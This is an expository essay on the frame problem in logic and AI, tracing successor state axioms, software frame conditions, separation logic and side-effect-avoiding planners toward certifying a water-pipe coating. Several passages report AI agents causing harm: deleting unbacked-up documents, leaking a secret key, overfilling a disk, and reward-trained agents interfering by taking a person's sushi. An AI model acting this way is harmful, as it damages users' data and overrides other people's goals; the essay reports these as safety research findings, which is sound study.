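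Schubert also found a case where closure axioms are safer than defaults. A robot drops an object, and we don't know whether it is fragile. The effect axiom is that fragile things break when dropped, and the closure axiom is that a thing that breaks has been dropped. Together they correctly leave open whether this object broke. Under both McCarthy's and Reiter's methods, it follows that the object did not break, because it was unbroken before and nothing we know forces a change. Default reasoning, which was too weak in the shooting problem, is too strong here, because it also implies that the object was not fragile, and we have no evidence for that. An engineer who does not know whether a pipe coating reacts with a disinfectant would not want to use a logic that implies it does not.

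### One formula for each fluent

In 1991 Reiter combined the effect axioms and the closure axioms for a fluent into a single formula, the successor state axiom. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) and *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque) both illustrate it with examples of objects that break.

Let F be a fluent that is either true or false, a any action and s any situation. F(s) means that F is true in s, and F(do(a, s)) means that F is true after a. Write γ⁺(a, s) for the condition under which doing a in s makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for the condition under which it makes F false. If F is "x is broken", then γ⁺ is that a is the dropping of x and x is fragile, or that a is the explosion of a bomb next to x. The condition γ⁻ is that a is the repair of x. The effect axioms for F then reduce to two:

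γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))

γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

Next comes the completeness assumption, which is that these two formulas cover all the ways in which an action can change F. Stated as closure axioms, it reads

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

If F was false and becomes true, the condition for making it true must have held, and likewise in the other direction. From these four formulas we can derive Reiter's:

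F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action exactly when either the action made it true or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

We first show that the right-hand side implies the left. If γ⁺ holds, F is true after the action by the first effect axiom. If F was true before and γ⁻ does not hold, F must still be true, because otherwise the second closure axiom would give us γ⁻. Conversely, suppose F is true after the action. If it was false before, the first closure axiom gives us γ⁺. If it was true before, γ⁻ cannot hold, because the second effect axiom would have made F false. Recovering the original four formulas from the single one also requires that no action makes F both true and false at once.

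The axiom covers actions that leave F unchanged without mentioning them, because the variable a ranges over all actions. These include opening a door or, in Brachman and Levesque's example, electing a new prime minister of Canada. Replacing many short axioms with a few does not usually make those few enormous, because, as Brachman and Levesque point out, the length of a successor state axiom grows with the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

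### Forty-five formulas for the coating

The water utility's model had 5 actions and 40 fluents, and needed 185 frame axioms. Suppose that one of the fluents is sealed(w, s), which is true when an unbroken film covers the inside of pipe w. Curing seals the pipe if somebody has coated it. Flushing breaks the film, but only if the disinfectant is too strong. The successor state axiom is

sealed(w, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = cure(w) ∧ coated(w, s)) ∨ (sealed(w, s) ∧ ¬(a = flush(w) ∧ strong(w, s)))

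It follows that a sealed pipe stays sealed when water runs through it or stands in it, although neither appears in the formula. Fluents with numerical values work similarly. For the pipe's bore, the axiom gives a slightly smaller value if a is the action of coating that pipe, and otherwise the old value. This axiom implies that flushing leaves the bore unchanged, which previously required a separate frame axiom.

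The model needs 40 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 5 precondition axioms, one for each action, giving the conditions under which the action is possible. For example, a crew can coat a pipe only if its wall is dry. These 45 formulas replace the 185 frame axioms and the 15 statements of what the actions change. The model also needs the premise that different names stand for different actions. This means distinguishing 10 pairs of names, which a program can write out.

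The reduction is greater in larger models. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, and each action still changing 3 fluents, the old method would need 99,700 frame axioms and Reiter's would need 1,100 formulas. Adding a sixth action to the small model now requires one new precondition axiom and changes to three existing formulas, instead of 37 more frame axioms.

### The price, and the word "sometimes"

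The 15 statements of change can concern at most 15 different fluents. No action in the model changes any of the other 25 or more, and their successor state axioms are very simple. If the water's lead content is one of them, its axiom is

lead(w, do(a, s)) = lead(w, s)

The utility hoped to prove this formula because it implies that no sequence of coating, curing, running, standing and flushing will ever raise the lead content. But its only basis is that nobody wrote an effect axiom about lead. If the coating does release lead, the formula is false, and the proof checker will still accept the certificate.

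The effect axioms alone would have left the question open. The completeness assumption turns a missing effect axiom into a theorem that the effect does not occur. Brachman and Levesque list "no inadvertent omissions" among the advantages of generating frame axioms by a procedure. That is true of frame axioms, but a missing effect axiom may now be easier to overlook. An engineer writing 185 frame axioms by hand would eventually write the one about coating and lead, and might wonder whether it was true.

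A murder mystery in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher 1999) depends on the same assumption. A man pours milk into his aunt's tea. She drinks it and dies of poison, and a witness is sure that he had no chance to poison the tea beforehand. The formal proof that the milk was poisoned works because, in Thielscher's axioms, a substance can become poisonous only if somebody mixes something poisonous into it. This excludes other explanations, such as poison on the rim of the cup.

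Reiter called his method "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of his 1991 paper, and the "sometimes" is fair. The method requires that whoever writes the axioms know all the causal laws and that actions have definite results. Course notes from York University limit the claim of success to such domains and give flipping a coin as an action they exclude. Brachman and Levesque add that every change in their version comes from a named action, which rules out hidden events. In the utility's current model, a plumber cutting into the pipe would be a hidden event. Bacchus and colleagues also assume that no general laws link fluents, because such laws can bring in effects that no effect axiom covers.

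Researchers have since relaxed some of these limits. Bacchus and colleagues handle uncertain results by treating an uncertain action as one of several definite ones. A robot told to advance 0.7 metres may advance 0.8, so they describe a separate action for each distance it might cover and don't specify which one took place. Each action has a definite result, so Reiter's axioms still apply.

McIlraith's (1997) *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* extends Reiter's method and borrows his qualification, "sometimes". McIlraith was uneasy that the method's justification rested on an informal appeal to completeness, so she supplied a formal one, using a version of circumscription that minimises some things before others. Circumscription had failed on the shooting problem, but with these more careful priorities it yields exactly Reiter's axioms where no laws link the fluents.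 The result explains what it means to treat a set of causal laws as complete, but chemists would have to determine whether the laws for a real pipe are complete.

### From Prolog to the Space Shuttle

The frame default had meanwhile fallen out of favour, and Lifschitz calls 1987 a bad year for it. Nobody had applied it to a specific domain, the related idea of minimising change had failed, and explanation closure seemed to make defaults unnecessary. But the shooting problem had never tested the frame default itself, because Hanks and McDermott used a default about abnormality when they restated their example in Reiter's logic.

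Help came from the programming language Prolog, in which a rule can have a condition that succeeds when the program fails to prove something. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux reported that such rules behave like Reiter's defaults. The condition "the program cannot prove that x is outside" plays the role of "it is consistent to assume that x is inside". Prolog was therefore already a partial implementation of default logic, although nobody had thought of using it that way. Lifschitz writes the story of Alice and Bob as a six-line program, which returns Bob and Alice when queried for who is in the room after Bob enters.

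To write the story as a program, Lifschitz had to turn the effect axiom into a one-way rule, which lets us conclude from "x enters" that x is in the room, but not from "x is not in the room" that x did not enter. The same change rules out the second story about the gun, which depended on reasoning backwards from a living victim to an unloaded gun. A one-way rule from a loaded gun and a shot to a death does not allow that step. No other rule implies that the gun is unloaded after the wait, so the frame default keeps it loaded, and the victim dies. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues make a similar point about the rules in planning programs, observing that if such a rule worked in both directions, shooting at a living person would magically unload the gun.

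Prolog can run forever on some programs. Answer set solvers, which came later, avoid this by borrowing techniques from fast solvers for propositional logic, and can list every stable set of conclusions that a program allows. One application, the RCS Advisor, dealt with the system that manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit. It let users check whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. One of its rules is a frame default under which a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program can show otherwise. Its developers preferred defaults to explanation closure because flipping a switch in such a system has many indirect effects, which are hard to handle with closure axioms.

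Lifschitz concludes that by 2001 the frame default had been "fully exonerated". He has a stake in this conclusion, since he and Michael Gelfond devised the theory behind the answer set solvers. But anyone can run the program about Alice and Bob, and the shuttle was a real application. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem "more-or-less solved", even though it requires a full solution to cope with simultaneous actions, uncertain results, continuous change and indirect effects. It adds that researchers who only want to build better and more useful programs can ignore the objections of Fodor and Dreyfus. That seems right for a program that plans manoeuvres, but it is less clear for a program whose output is a guarantee that nothing bad will happen, because whether the guarantee holds depends on effects that its programmers did not think of.

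### "Nothing else" in one line

The successor state axioms still take one formula per fluent, which would be a burden in a model with millions of fluents. Logicians can do better by treating fluents as objects that a formula can refer to, as they already do with actions. Schubert credits Robert Kowalski with showing in 1979 that all the frame axioms for one action then collapse into one. Suppose that coating a pipe changes only whether the pipe is coated, its bore and the roughness of its wall. With value(f, s) for the value of fluent f in situation s, we can write

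f ≠ coated(w) ∧ f ≠ bore(w) ∧ f ≠ roughness(w) → value(f, do(coat(w), s)) = value(f, s)

Coating pipe w changes those three fluents and nothing else. This line replaces 37 frame axioms, and five such lines, one for each action, replace all 185. The line would be the same length if the model had 40,000 fluents. Programmers use clauses of this kind in software specifications.

A formula can describe an enormous number of changes just as briefly. To cast doubt on the idea that most things stay the same, Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so that switching the fridge off changes every particle in the universe. But as the encyclopedia entry notes, logic can describe this effect concisely, since one formula covers every particle.

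Short axioms do not guarantee short proofs. Thielscher distinguishes the effort of stating what does not change from the effort of computing it. To prove that the tea killed the aunt, one must first prove that she was still alive after the milk was poured, and a long plan can require thousands of such steps. The computer does this work, which can take little computation. Schubert showed that McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates what an action affects and leaves the rest alone, gives only correct conclusions when suitable closure axioms support it.

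This view implies that a harm specification need not be impractically long. Under the methods of 1969, the utility would have had to list every property of the water, the pipe and the neighbourhood that the coating must leave alone. Now it can name the few changes it wants and forbid all others in one line, at least for properties that the model has a fluent for. Reiter's axioms do not similarly shorten the work of finding out what the coating does, because they take the list of its effects as given.

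## The view that "nothing else changes" can be checked as a requirement

A planner that uses Reiter's axioms assumes that nothing changes beyond what the axioms mention, so a forgotten effect makes the proof easier, as it did with the lead in the coating. Software engineers write "nothing else changes" into a specification as a requirement and reject any program that violates it. A forgotten effect then makes the proof fail, because the verifier analyzes the program itself and finds the effect there.

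### Closing one valve

Engineers commonly specify a procedure, a named part of a program, with a precondition that must hold before it runs and a postcondition that must hold afterwards. Suppose a procedure in the water utility's control software closes valve v. Its precondition is that v is open, and its postcondition is that v is closed. A procedure that closes v and opens every other valve in the city satisfies this specification. To exclude it, an engineer has to add that the other valves, the pumps, the alarm settings and the maintenance records stay as they were. When somebody later adds chlorine dosing to the software, the postcondition of every existing procedure needs another clause.

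Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter described this problem in *And Nothing Else Changes* (1993) and expanded the paper in 1995 as *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*. They found that specifications of this kind become long, cumbersome and hard to change, and attributed this to the lack of a way to state that a procedure changes only what it has to. The problem is worst in object-oriented programs, where one kind of object can inherit the procedures of another and add data that those procedures don't refer to.

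Their remedy was explanation closure, which Haas and Schubert had worked out for robots. For the valves, with a prime marking the value after the procedure has run, such an axiom would be

status′(v) ≠ status(v) → proc = close(v) ∨ proc = open(v)

If the status of valve v changed, the procedure that ran was either the one that closes v or the one that opens it. One such axiom for each kind of data replaces a clause in nearly every postcondition. Borgida and colleagues proposed an algorithm that generates these axioms for specifications in a restricted language. They also thought the axioms would remind engineers of things they had forgotten to specify. An engineer who reads that only two procedures can change a valve's status may remember that the emergency shutdown also changes it.

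Schubert's robot used such an axiom as a premise to conclude that it was still holding an object after walking. In a specification, the axiom is instead a requirement the programmer must meet, so if the code that starts a pump also moves a valve, the code is wrong.

### Permission to write

Many verifiers now express this requirement as a frame condition, a clause that lists what a procedure may change. OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, treats anything the clause leaves out as unchanged. A procedure may not assign to an unlisted memory location, even if it assigns the value already there. This makes the check simple, because a tool or a reader can check each assignment without working out any values.

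Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, calls its version a modifies clause. The valve procedure would begin like this:

    method Close(v: Valve)
      requires v.isOpen
      modifies v
      ensures !v.isOpen

Dafny uses the third line to check both the body of Close and any program that calls it. In the body, it rejects any assignment to an existing object other than v. In a calling program, it assumes that the call leaves every other existing object unchanged. The calling program can therefore rely on the no-change default, which Dafny has proved by checking the body. Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference* adds that a procedure's frame includes any objects the procedure creates, so it can use scratch storage without declaring it.

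The clause limits where changes happen, and the postcondition has to limit what they are. Permission to modify v covers all of v's data, so Close could also change the valve's serial number. An engineer can prevent this by giving permission to modify only the field isOpen.

### Two cells of memory

A list of permitted objects protects the rest only if the verifier can determine which names refer to which objects. If w is a second name for valve v, closing v also closes w. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) illustrates the problem with a short program that reverses a list. The program works only if the two lists it handles share no storage. If it must leave a third list unchanged, the specification must also rule out sharing between that list and each of the other two. With ten lists, the specification would have to rule out sharing for 45 pairs.

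Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic to deal with this. In their notation, x ↦ 0 describes a memory with exactly one cell, which has address x and contains 0. The formula P ∗ Q, read "P and separately Q", is true of a memory if we can split it into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q. The specification {P} C {Q} means that if command C starts in a memory satisfying P, it never touches a cell outside that memory except for new ones it allocates, and Q holds if C finishes.

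The central rule is the frame rule, which, according to O'Hearn (2019), in a review also called *Separation Logic*, its inventors named in homage to the frame problem in AI:

from {P} C {Q} infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

provided that C modifies no variable that occurs in R.

Suppose the command is [x] := 2, which stores 2 in the cell at address x. Its specification needs to mention only that cell:

{x ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}

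Now add a second cell, at address y, by taking y ↦ 0 as R. The rule gives

{x ↦ 0 ∗ y ↦ 0} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 ∗ y ↦ 0}

The second cell still contains 0, and nobody had to state that storing a value at x leaves y unchanged. The same would be true if R described a million cells.

*Software Specification*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Lisbon, points out that the rule fails with the ordinary "and". If "the cell at x contains 0" and "the cell at y contains 0" are about the same cell, the command changes that cell's content to 2 and makes the statement about y false. The separating ∗ excludes this case because one cell cannot lie in both parts of the memory.

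The side condition is needed because ∗ divides cells but not variables. The command y := [x] copies the contents of the cell at x into the variable y. It changes no cell, but y now stands for a different address, so y ↦ 0 may no longer be true.

The rule is sound because of how programs run. In Reynolds's definition of the programming language, a command that reads, writes or frees a cell outside its memory stops with a fault, and a specification holds only if the command never faults. Suppose {P} C {Q} holds, and we start C in a memory with two separate parts, one satisfying P and the other R. C would run without a fault on the first part alone, so it doesn't depend on the second. With both parts present, it does the same work on the first and leaves the second unchanged. When it finishes, the first part satisfies Q and the second still satisfies R.

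The ban on faults is essential because the frame rule is unsound when specifications tolerate errors, as *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) points out. Suppose a specification could hold even when the command faults. The command [x] := 2 always faults when started with empty memory, so it would satisfy a specification that memory is empty before and after it runs. The frame rule would then let us add x ↦ 0 to both sides and "prove" that the cell still contains 0 after the command has stored 2 in it.

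O'Hearn illustrates the rule with a procedure that deletes a tree of records by deleting the left branch, then the right branch, then the root. The second step works only if the first has left the right branch intact. The procedure's specification mentions only the tree it receives, and the frame rule guarantees that anything separate from that tree is unchanged. Without the rule, O'Hearn notes, the specification would have to include some form of frame axioms. Engineers have used separation logic to verify a file system that survives crashes and the core of a commercial operating system. Facebook's Infer, a tool based on the same logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month when O'Hearn wrote. Logicians are still extending the rule, and *Hyper Separation Logic* (2026) proves its version sound, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

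This is the best evidence that one can prove "nothing else changes" about a complicated artifact, but the proof depends on the artifact faulting if it reaches outside its memory. Nothing like a fault occurs when a pipe coating reacts with chlorine. A verifier can also read a program's assignments directly from the program, but it cannot read a coating's effects from the recipe and has to take them from the world model. Even for software, the rule covers only memory and not, for example, how long a computation takes.

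### Deleting paper.tex

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to impose a similar requirement on agents that act in the world. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that it had not backed up.

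They defined two kinds of constraint. Let W₀ be the description of the world before a plan begins, Wⱼ the description after its j-th action, and Wₙ the description after the last. The symbol ⊨ means "implies". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j and whatever objects we put in place of the variables in C,

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C

A plan with goal G satisfies restore(C) if

if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C or G ⊨ ¬C

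The first constraint applies at every step, and the agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by violating the constraint. The second applies only when the plan is finished, and the agent may ignore it if the goal itself requires C to be false. For example, restore(compressed(f)) lets an agent uncompress an old mail file to search it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards.

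Neither constraint requires the agent to make C true. If a user wants all files to be private and one is already public, the agent can leave it public. Together, dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(¬P) amount to a frame condition on P, because P must keep its original truth value. Any collection of these constraints is consistent, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, provided nothing else changes the world.

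To protect the documents, the user writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which requires anything that is a file at the start to remain a file or be on a backup tape. The planner now considers deleting paper.tex. Before it adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and works out when the two would conflict. Here they conflict if paper.tex is not on tape, and the planner has four possible repairs.

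The planner can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start, but paper.tex existed then. It can *confront* an effect that occurs only under some condition by making that condition false, but deletion removes the file unconditionally. It can *evade* the conflict by making the other half of the constraint true, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape first. If it can't do that, it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free up space.

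Each comparison takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of basic statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint once the planner has put it into a standard form. An action with 3 effects and a constraint with 40 parts would need on the order of 120 steps. Finding a plan that passes may take much longer. Ruling out actions can shorten the search, but it can also make the planner look much deeper for a safe plan, or keep it from ever halting.

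The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, it is the only cause of change, its actions have completely predictable effects, and the description of each action lists every change the action makes. Weld and Etzioni avoided the ramification problem by banning general laws that could imply further changes, a restriction they called "unpalatable" but standard. If the description of deleting a file omits the fact that other documents include the file's text, no constraint will protect those documents. They did not present their two constraints as the right way to formalise harm, and they ended by asking how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

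Software agents now do the kind of work that Weld and Etzioni imagined, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks on ordinary computers, includes checks for side effects. In one case, an agent noticed that about 398 MB of disk space remained and still downloaded 372 MB of audio files. In another, an agent could upload a project as asked while leaking a secret access key stored in one of the project's files. The analysis covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. A dont-disturb constraint could have ruled out either mistake, but someone would have had to write one about disk space and another about access keys.

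Repairing damage can also do harm. Weld and Etzioni noticed that cleaning a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so their planner checks the cleaning steps as well. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 230 people compared recovery plans for an agent that had already caused harm. One question was whether a plan would cause "side harms".

### The beaver and the raccoon

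In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, the user lists what to leave alone. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) reverses this and asks the planner to leave alone everything the goal does not mention. It defines a fluent side effect as a fluent that has a different value after the plan than before it, although the goal did not call for the change. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with as few of these side effects as possible.

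Klassen and colleagues add bookkeeping steps to the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can find a plan with the fewest side effects. Once the plan has reached its goal, it must check off every fluent that the goal left out. Checking off a fluent adds a penalty of 1 if the fluent has changed and 0 if it hasn't, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

They tried this in a small artificial world where a robot truck must reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 fluents that the goal did not mention and made all three animal goals unreachable. The fluent-preserving plan changed only 13, but it still blocked all three goals, because counting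 changed fluents does not distinguish the squares the animals need from the others.

Klassen and colleagues therefore also defined a goal side effect, which occurs when a plan makes another agent's goal unreachable. When the planner minimised such effects, the truck blocked only one of the three goals. This is a better measure of harm to the animals, but it again requires somebody to list the goals that others might have. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list may do more damage to goals that are not on it.

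Counting changes did better in one of their warehouse problems. The fluent-preserving plan reduced the changes from 14 to 10 and the blocked goals from 2 to 0, but it took about 7 seconds to find, compared with 0.4 seconds for an ordinary plan. When the experimenters added two irrelevant copies of every object, the time rose to 163.5 seconds. They attribute the poor scaling to the simple way their program expands each problem before solving it, and suggest improvements.

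The Toronto group has since widened the definition in *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) to include unintended changes to what agents know or believe. A pipe coating that hides cracks from inspection cameras would have a side effect of this kind, even if it did not affect the cracks. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses the older type of constraint, a condition that must stay false throughout a plan. Its planner learns from its search which states make that condition unavoidable.

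### Sushi on a conveyor belt

Simply counting changes is reasonable in classical planning because nothing happens there unless the agent does it, but it can backfire elsewhere. Klassen and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent penalized for any distance between the present state and the initial one will also "resist any other source of change", including natural processes and the actions of other agents.

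Weld and Etzioni had noticed a version of this problem when they considered constraints that would make the agent clean up after everyone. The agent would not know what other people were trying to do, so it might undo their work or tidy up while they were still busy.

Krakovna and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2020. Their method for avoiding side effects gives the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for any later task that needs the vase. But if a person is about to eat some food, the agent can preserve future tasks that need it by taking the food away.

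To define this, they begin with a baseline policy π′, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They then remove the reward for the current task, leaving only the extra reward. Let W_π(s₀) be the total that the agent can expect if it follows policy π from the initial state s₀. The extra reward creates an interference incentive if, for some policy π,

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task to do could then earn more by stepping in than by following the default.

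Their smallest example has only two states. By default the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can never return, but the agent can hold it in x₀. Let F(0) be the probability that a future task requires x₀, and F(1) the probability that one requires x₁. The number γ, slightly less than 1, reduces the value of tasks that take longer to complete. Holding the world in x₀ keeps both tasks possible, and the agent gains by doing so whenever

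F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99, the value used in some of the experiments, the agent interferes unless x₁ is at least 100 times as likely to be needed as x₀.

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline since the start. If the agent needs n steps to complete a future task and the imaginary agent needs n′, the task is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The agent therefore gains nothing by preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes every interference incentive when the results of actions are certain, and left the uncertain case for later work.

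The method was tested in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a person who will eat it, and taking the dish off the belt counts as interference. In the others, an agent that takes the shortest route to the goal breaks a vase or pushes boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

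| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Approximate version, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
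| Approximate version with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row shows a weakness of penalising only irreversible actions. Once the task itself requires one, such as collecting a coin that then disappears, the agent has already lost its reward and has no reason to avoid others. In the two rows without a baseline, the agents learned to interfere by taking the sushi. Adding the baseline nearly eliminated this without increasing side effects. But with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory and the approximate one still caused about one side effect per episode, so these results are weak evidence of how either method would perform on a city's water network.

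The starting point of the comparison also matters. In another of their examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. Some methods compare the agent's next action with doing nothing from that point on. Once the door is open, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing, so these methods give the agent no reason to close the door. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never opened the door does give it a reason.

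*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends a related penalty method by Turner and colleagues. The extended method adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent runs, instead of fixing it in advance, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

The criticism applies to a certificate too, although a coating has no incentives. Chlorine in drinking water decays by itself, and faster in summer. A clause requiring the chlorine content to stay the same would therefore reject every passive coating, and an AI system designing to meet it might produce a coating that releases chlorine. The utility wants the water in the coated pipe to always have at least as much chlorine as it would have had in the same pipe without the coating. To prove this, the system has to run the world model twice, with and without the coating.

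Someone must also decide what would have happened to the pipe without the coating. If it would have stayed in the ground and rusted, a coating passes the test even if it releases as much iron as the rust would have. If the utility would have replaced the pipe after five years, the same coating may fail. Krakovna and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the baseline, and acknowledge that the right one is not obvious in many settings.

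## The view that indirect effects and unforeseen conditions are the harder inheritance

On this view, logicians solved the frame problem by moving the difficulty into the causal laws, so anyone specifying harms is left mainly with the ramification and qualification problems. A clause saying that nothing else changes is only as accurate as its list of exceptions, and for a pipe coating someone has to write that list. Much of a coating's effect on a water supply is indirect, and some of it occurs only under conditions that nobody thought to mention.

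The history of the field gives the view some support. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, reports that researchers concentrated on the frame problem because it was more fundamental, and paid little attention to the qualification problem until they had several satisfactory solutions to the frame problem. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, calls listing every effect of an action "a difficult if not impossible task for complex domains". Lin's example is a large C program in which several variables, called pointers, can lead to the same place in memory, so changing the value of one changes the value of the others. It is hard to list all the pointers that an instruction affects, but easy to state the principle that pointers to the same place have the same value. Ideally, one would write down only the direct effect and the principle,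 and a computer would derive the indirect effects.

### Two latches

General laws in ordinary logic are not enough for this, as Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued. The standard example is Lin's suitcase, which has two latches and springs open when both are up. In ordinary logic, the law is

up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s) → open(s)

Suppose that the suitcase is closed, the left latch is up and the right latch is down. Somebody raises the right latch, and we expect the suitcase to open. But the law is also true if the suitcase stays closed and the left latch drops, because it is equivalent to

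up(right, s) ∧ ¬open(s) → ¬up(left, s)

| | Left latch | Right latch | Suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | up | down | closed |
| Expected outcome | up | up | open |
| Unwanted outcome | down | up | closed |

The no-change default does not decide between the outcomes. Each includes one change besides the raising of the right latch, and neither set of changes contains the other, so a rule that minimizes change accepts both. Thielscher's *Ramification and causality* describes the same problem in an electric circuit where a bulb is on exactly when two switches are closed. Under that law alone, closing the second switch could either turn on the bulb or make the first switch jump open.

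Lin's remedy was a new predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which is true if something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. The law about the suitcase becomes

up(left, s) ∧ up(right, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Under further axioms, a fluent is true if something causes it to be true, and false if something causes it to be false. Gustafsson and Doherty (1996), in *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, set out Lin's procedure step by step. First, we collect the effect axioms and causal laws, and assume that they supply the only causes. Then we add the axiom that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to be true or false. Finally, we determine which actions are possible.

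In the example, the person's action causes the right latch to be up. No law supplies a cause for the left latch to drop, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to be open. We have to minimise causes before adding the no-change axiom, because otherwise we could avoid a cause for the suitcase opening by inventing one for the left latch dropping.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, reached the same result with rules that work in only one direction. They define an indirect effect as a change that the action causes, where earlier definitions had asked only that the action imply it. Let S be the set of facts before the action, E its direct effect and C the set of causal rules. A set of facts S′ is a possible outcome if

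S′ = {L : (S ∩ S′) ∪ E ⊢_C L}

Here L is any basic fact or its negation, S ∩ S′ is the set of facts that did not change, and ⊢_C means "one can derive, using logic and the rules in C". So everything true after the action must follow from the unchanged facts, the direct effect and the causal rules.

We can test both suitcase outcomes against this definition. In the expected outcome, the only unchanged fact is that the left latch is up. Adding the direct effect gives two raised latches, and the rule then gives an open suitcase, so every fact has a source. In the unwanted outcome, the only unchanged fact is that the suitcase is closed. The rule derives nothing from this and the raised right latch, so the dropped left latch has no source and the outcome fails the test. If the rule were an ordinary implication, we could reason backwards to the dropped latch, and the outcome would pass.

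The definition also identifies some actions as impossible. Suppose a person is dead and the direct effect of an action is that this person walks. If we write the law as an implication from walking to being alive, the action brings the person back to life. If we instead write it as a rule that being dead causes not walking, no outcome satisfies the definition, so nobody can perform the action.

The same law can sometimes work either way. McCain and Turner adapt an example about an emperor who has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. One block is yellow, and somebody wants to paint the other yellow. Depending on how we write the decree, either the painting is impossible or it makes the first block change colour. We choose correctly because we know how decrees work, which is knowledge the decree itself does not contain.

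Thielscher's method also requires its user to specify which fluents can influence which others. After the direct effects, it applies rules such as "raising the right latch causes the suitcase to open if the left latch is up" one at a time until the result satisfies all the general laws. A program can generate these rules from the laws, but only with that information about influence. Supplying it is easy for a suitcase but may take research for a water pipe, since engineers who find that cloudy water and bacteria occur together still have to discover whether one causes the other.

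The idea of a cause also drew objections. In the online debate *Ramifications and sufficient causes*, Grünwald (1998) asked whether the fact that both latches are up causes the suitcase to be open, or whether only putting them up does. Lifschitz defended Lin with John Searle's example that gravity, which is not an event, explains why a table presses on the rug. Lin's view that a state can be a cause seems better suited to a pipe, where warm, standing water encourages bacteria for as long as it stands there.

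### The pump and the boiler

To use causal laws in a proof about many actions, it helps to write them as Reiter's successor state axioms. McIlraith showed how to convert them, with the example of a simplified power plant in which a pump fills a container called a header, which supplies a boiler. Under one law, water enters the header if the power supply and the pump are working and the pump is on. When an operator turns on the pump, minimising change allows three outcomes: water enters the header, the power supply fails, or the pump breaks.

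McIlraith excluded the two failures by treating each law as a partial definition of the fluent on its right-hand side. The law about the header can then change whether water enters it, but not whether the pump works. The conversion starts by sorting the fluents into layers, so that each depends only on fluents in lower layers. For each fluent, we combine the effect axioms with the laws that define it, extend the completeness assumption to indirect effects, and write the successor state axiom as Reiter did. We then substitute the axioms for the lower layers into those for the higher ones, until every axiom refers only to the situation before the action. The resulting axioms can be extremely long, in which case McIlraith suggests skipping the substitution.

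Laws like the emperor's decree become preconditions. In the power plant, the pump and the manual filling can never both be on, and an operator may not start manual filling while the alarm is sounding. After the conversion, an operator can start manual filling exactly when the alarm and the pump are both off.

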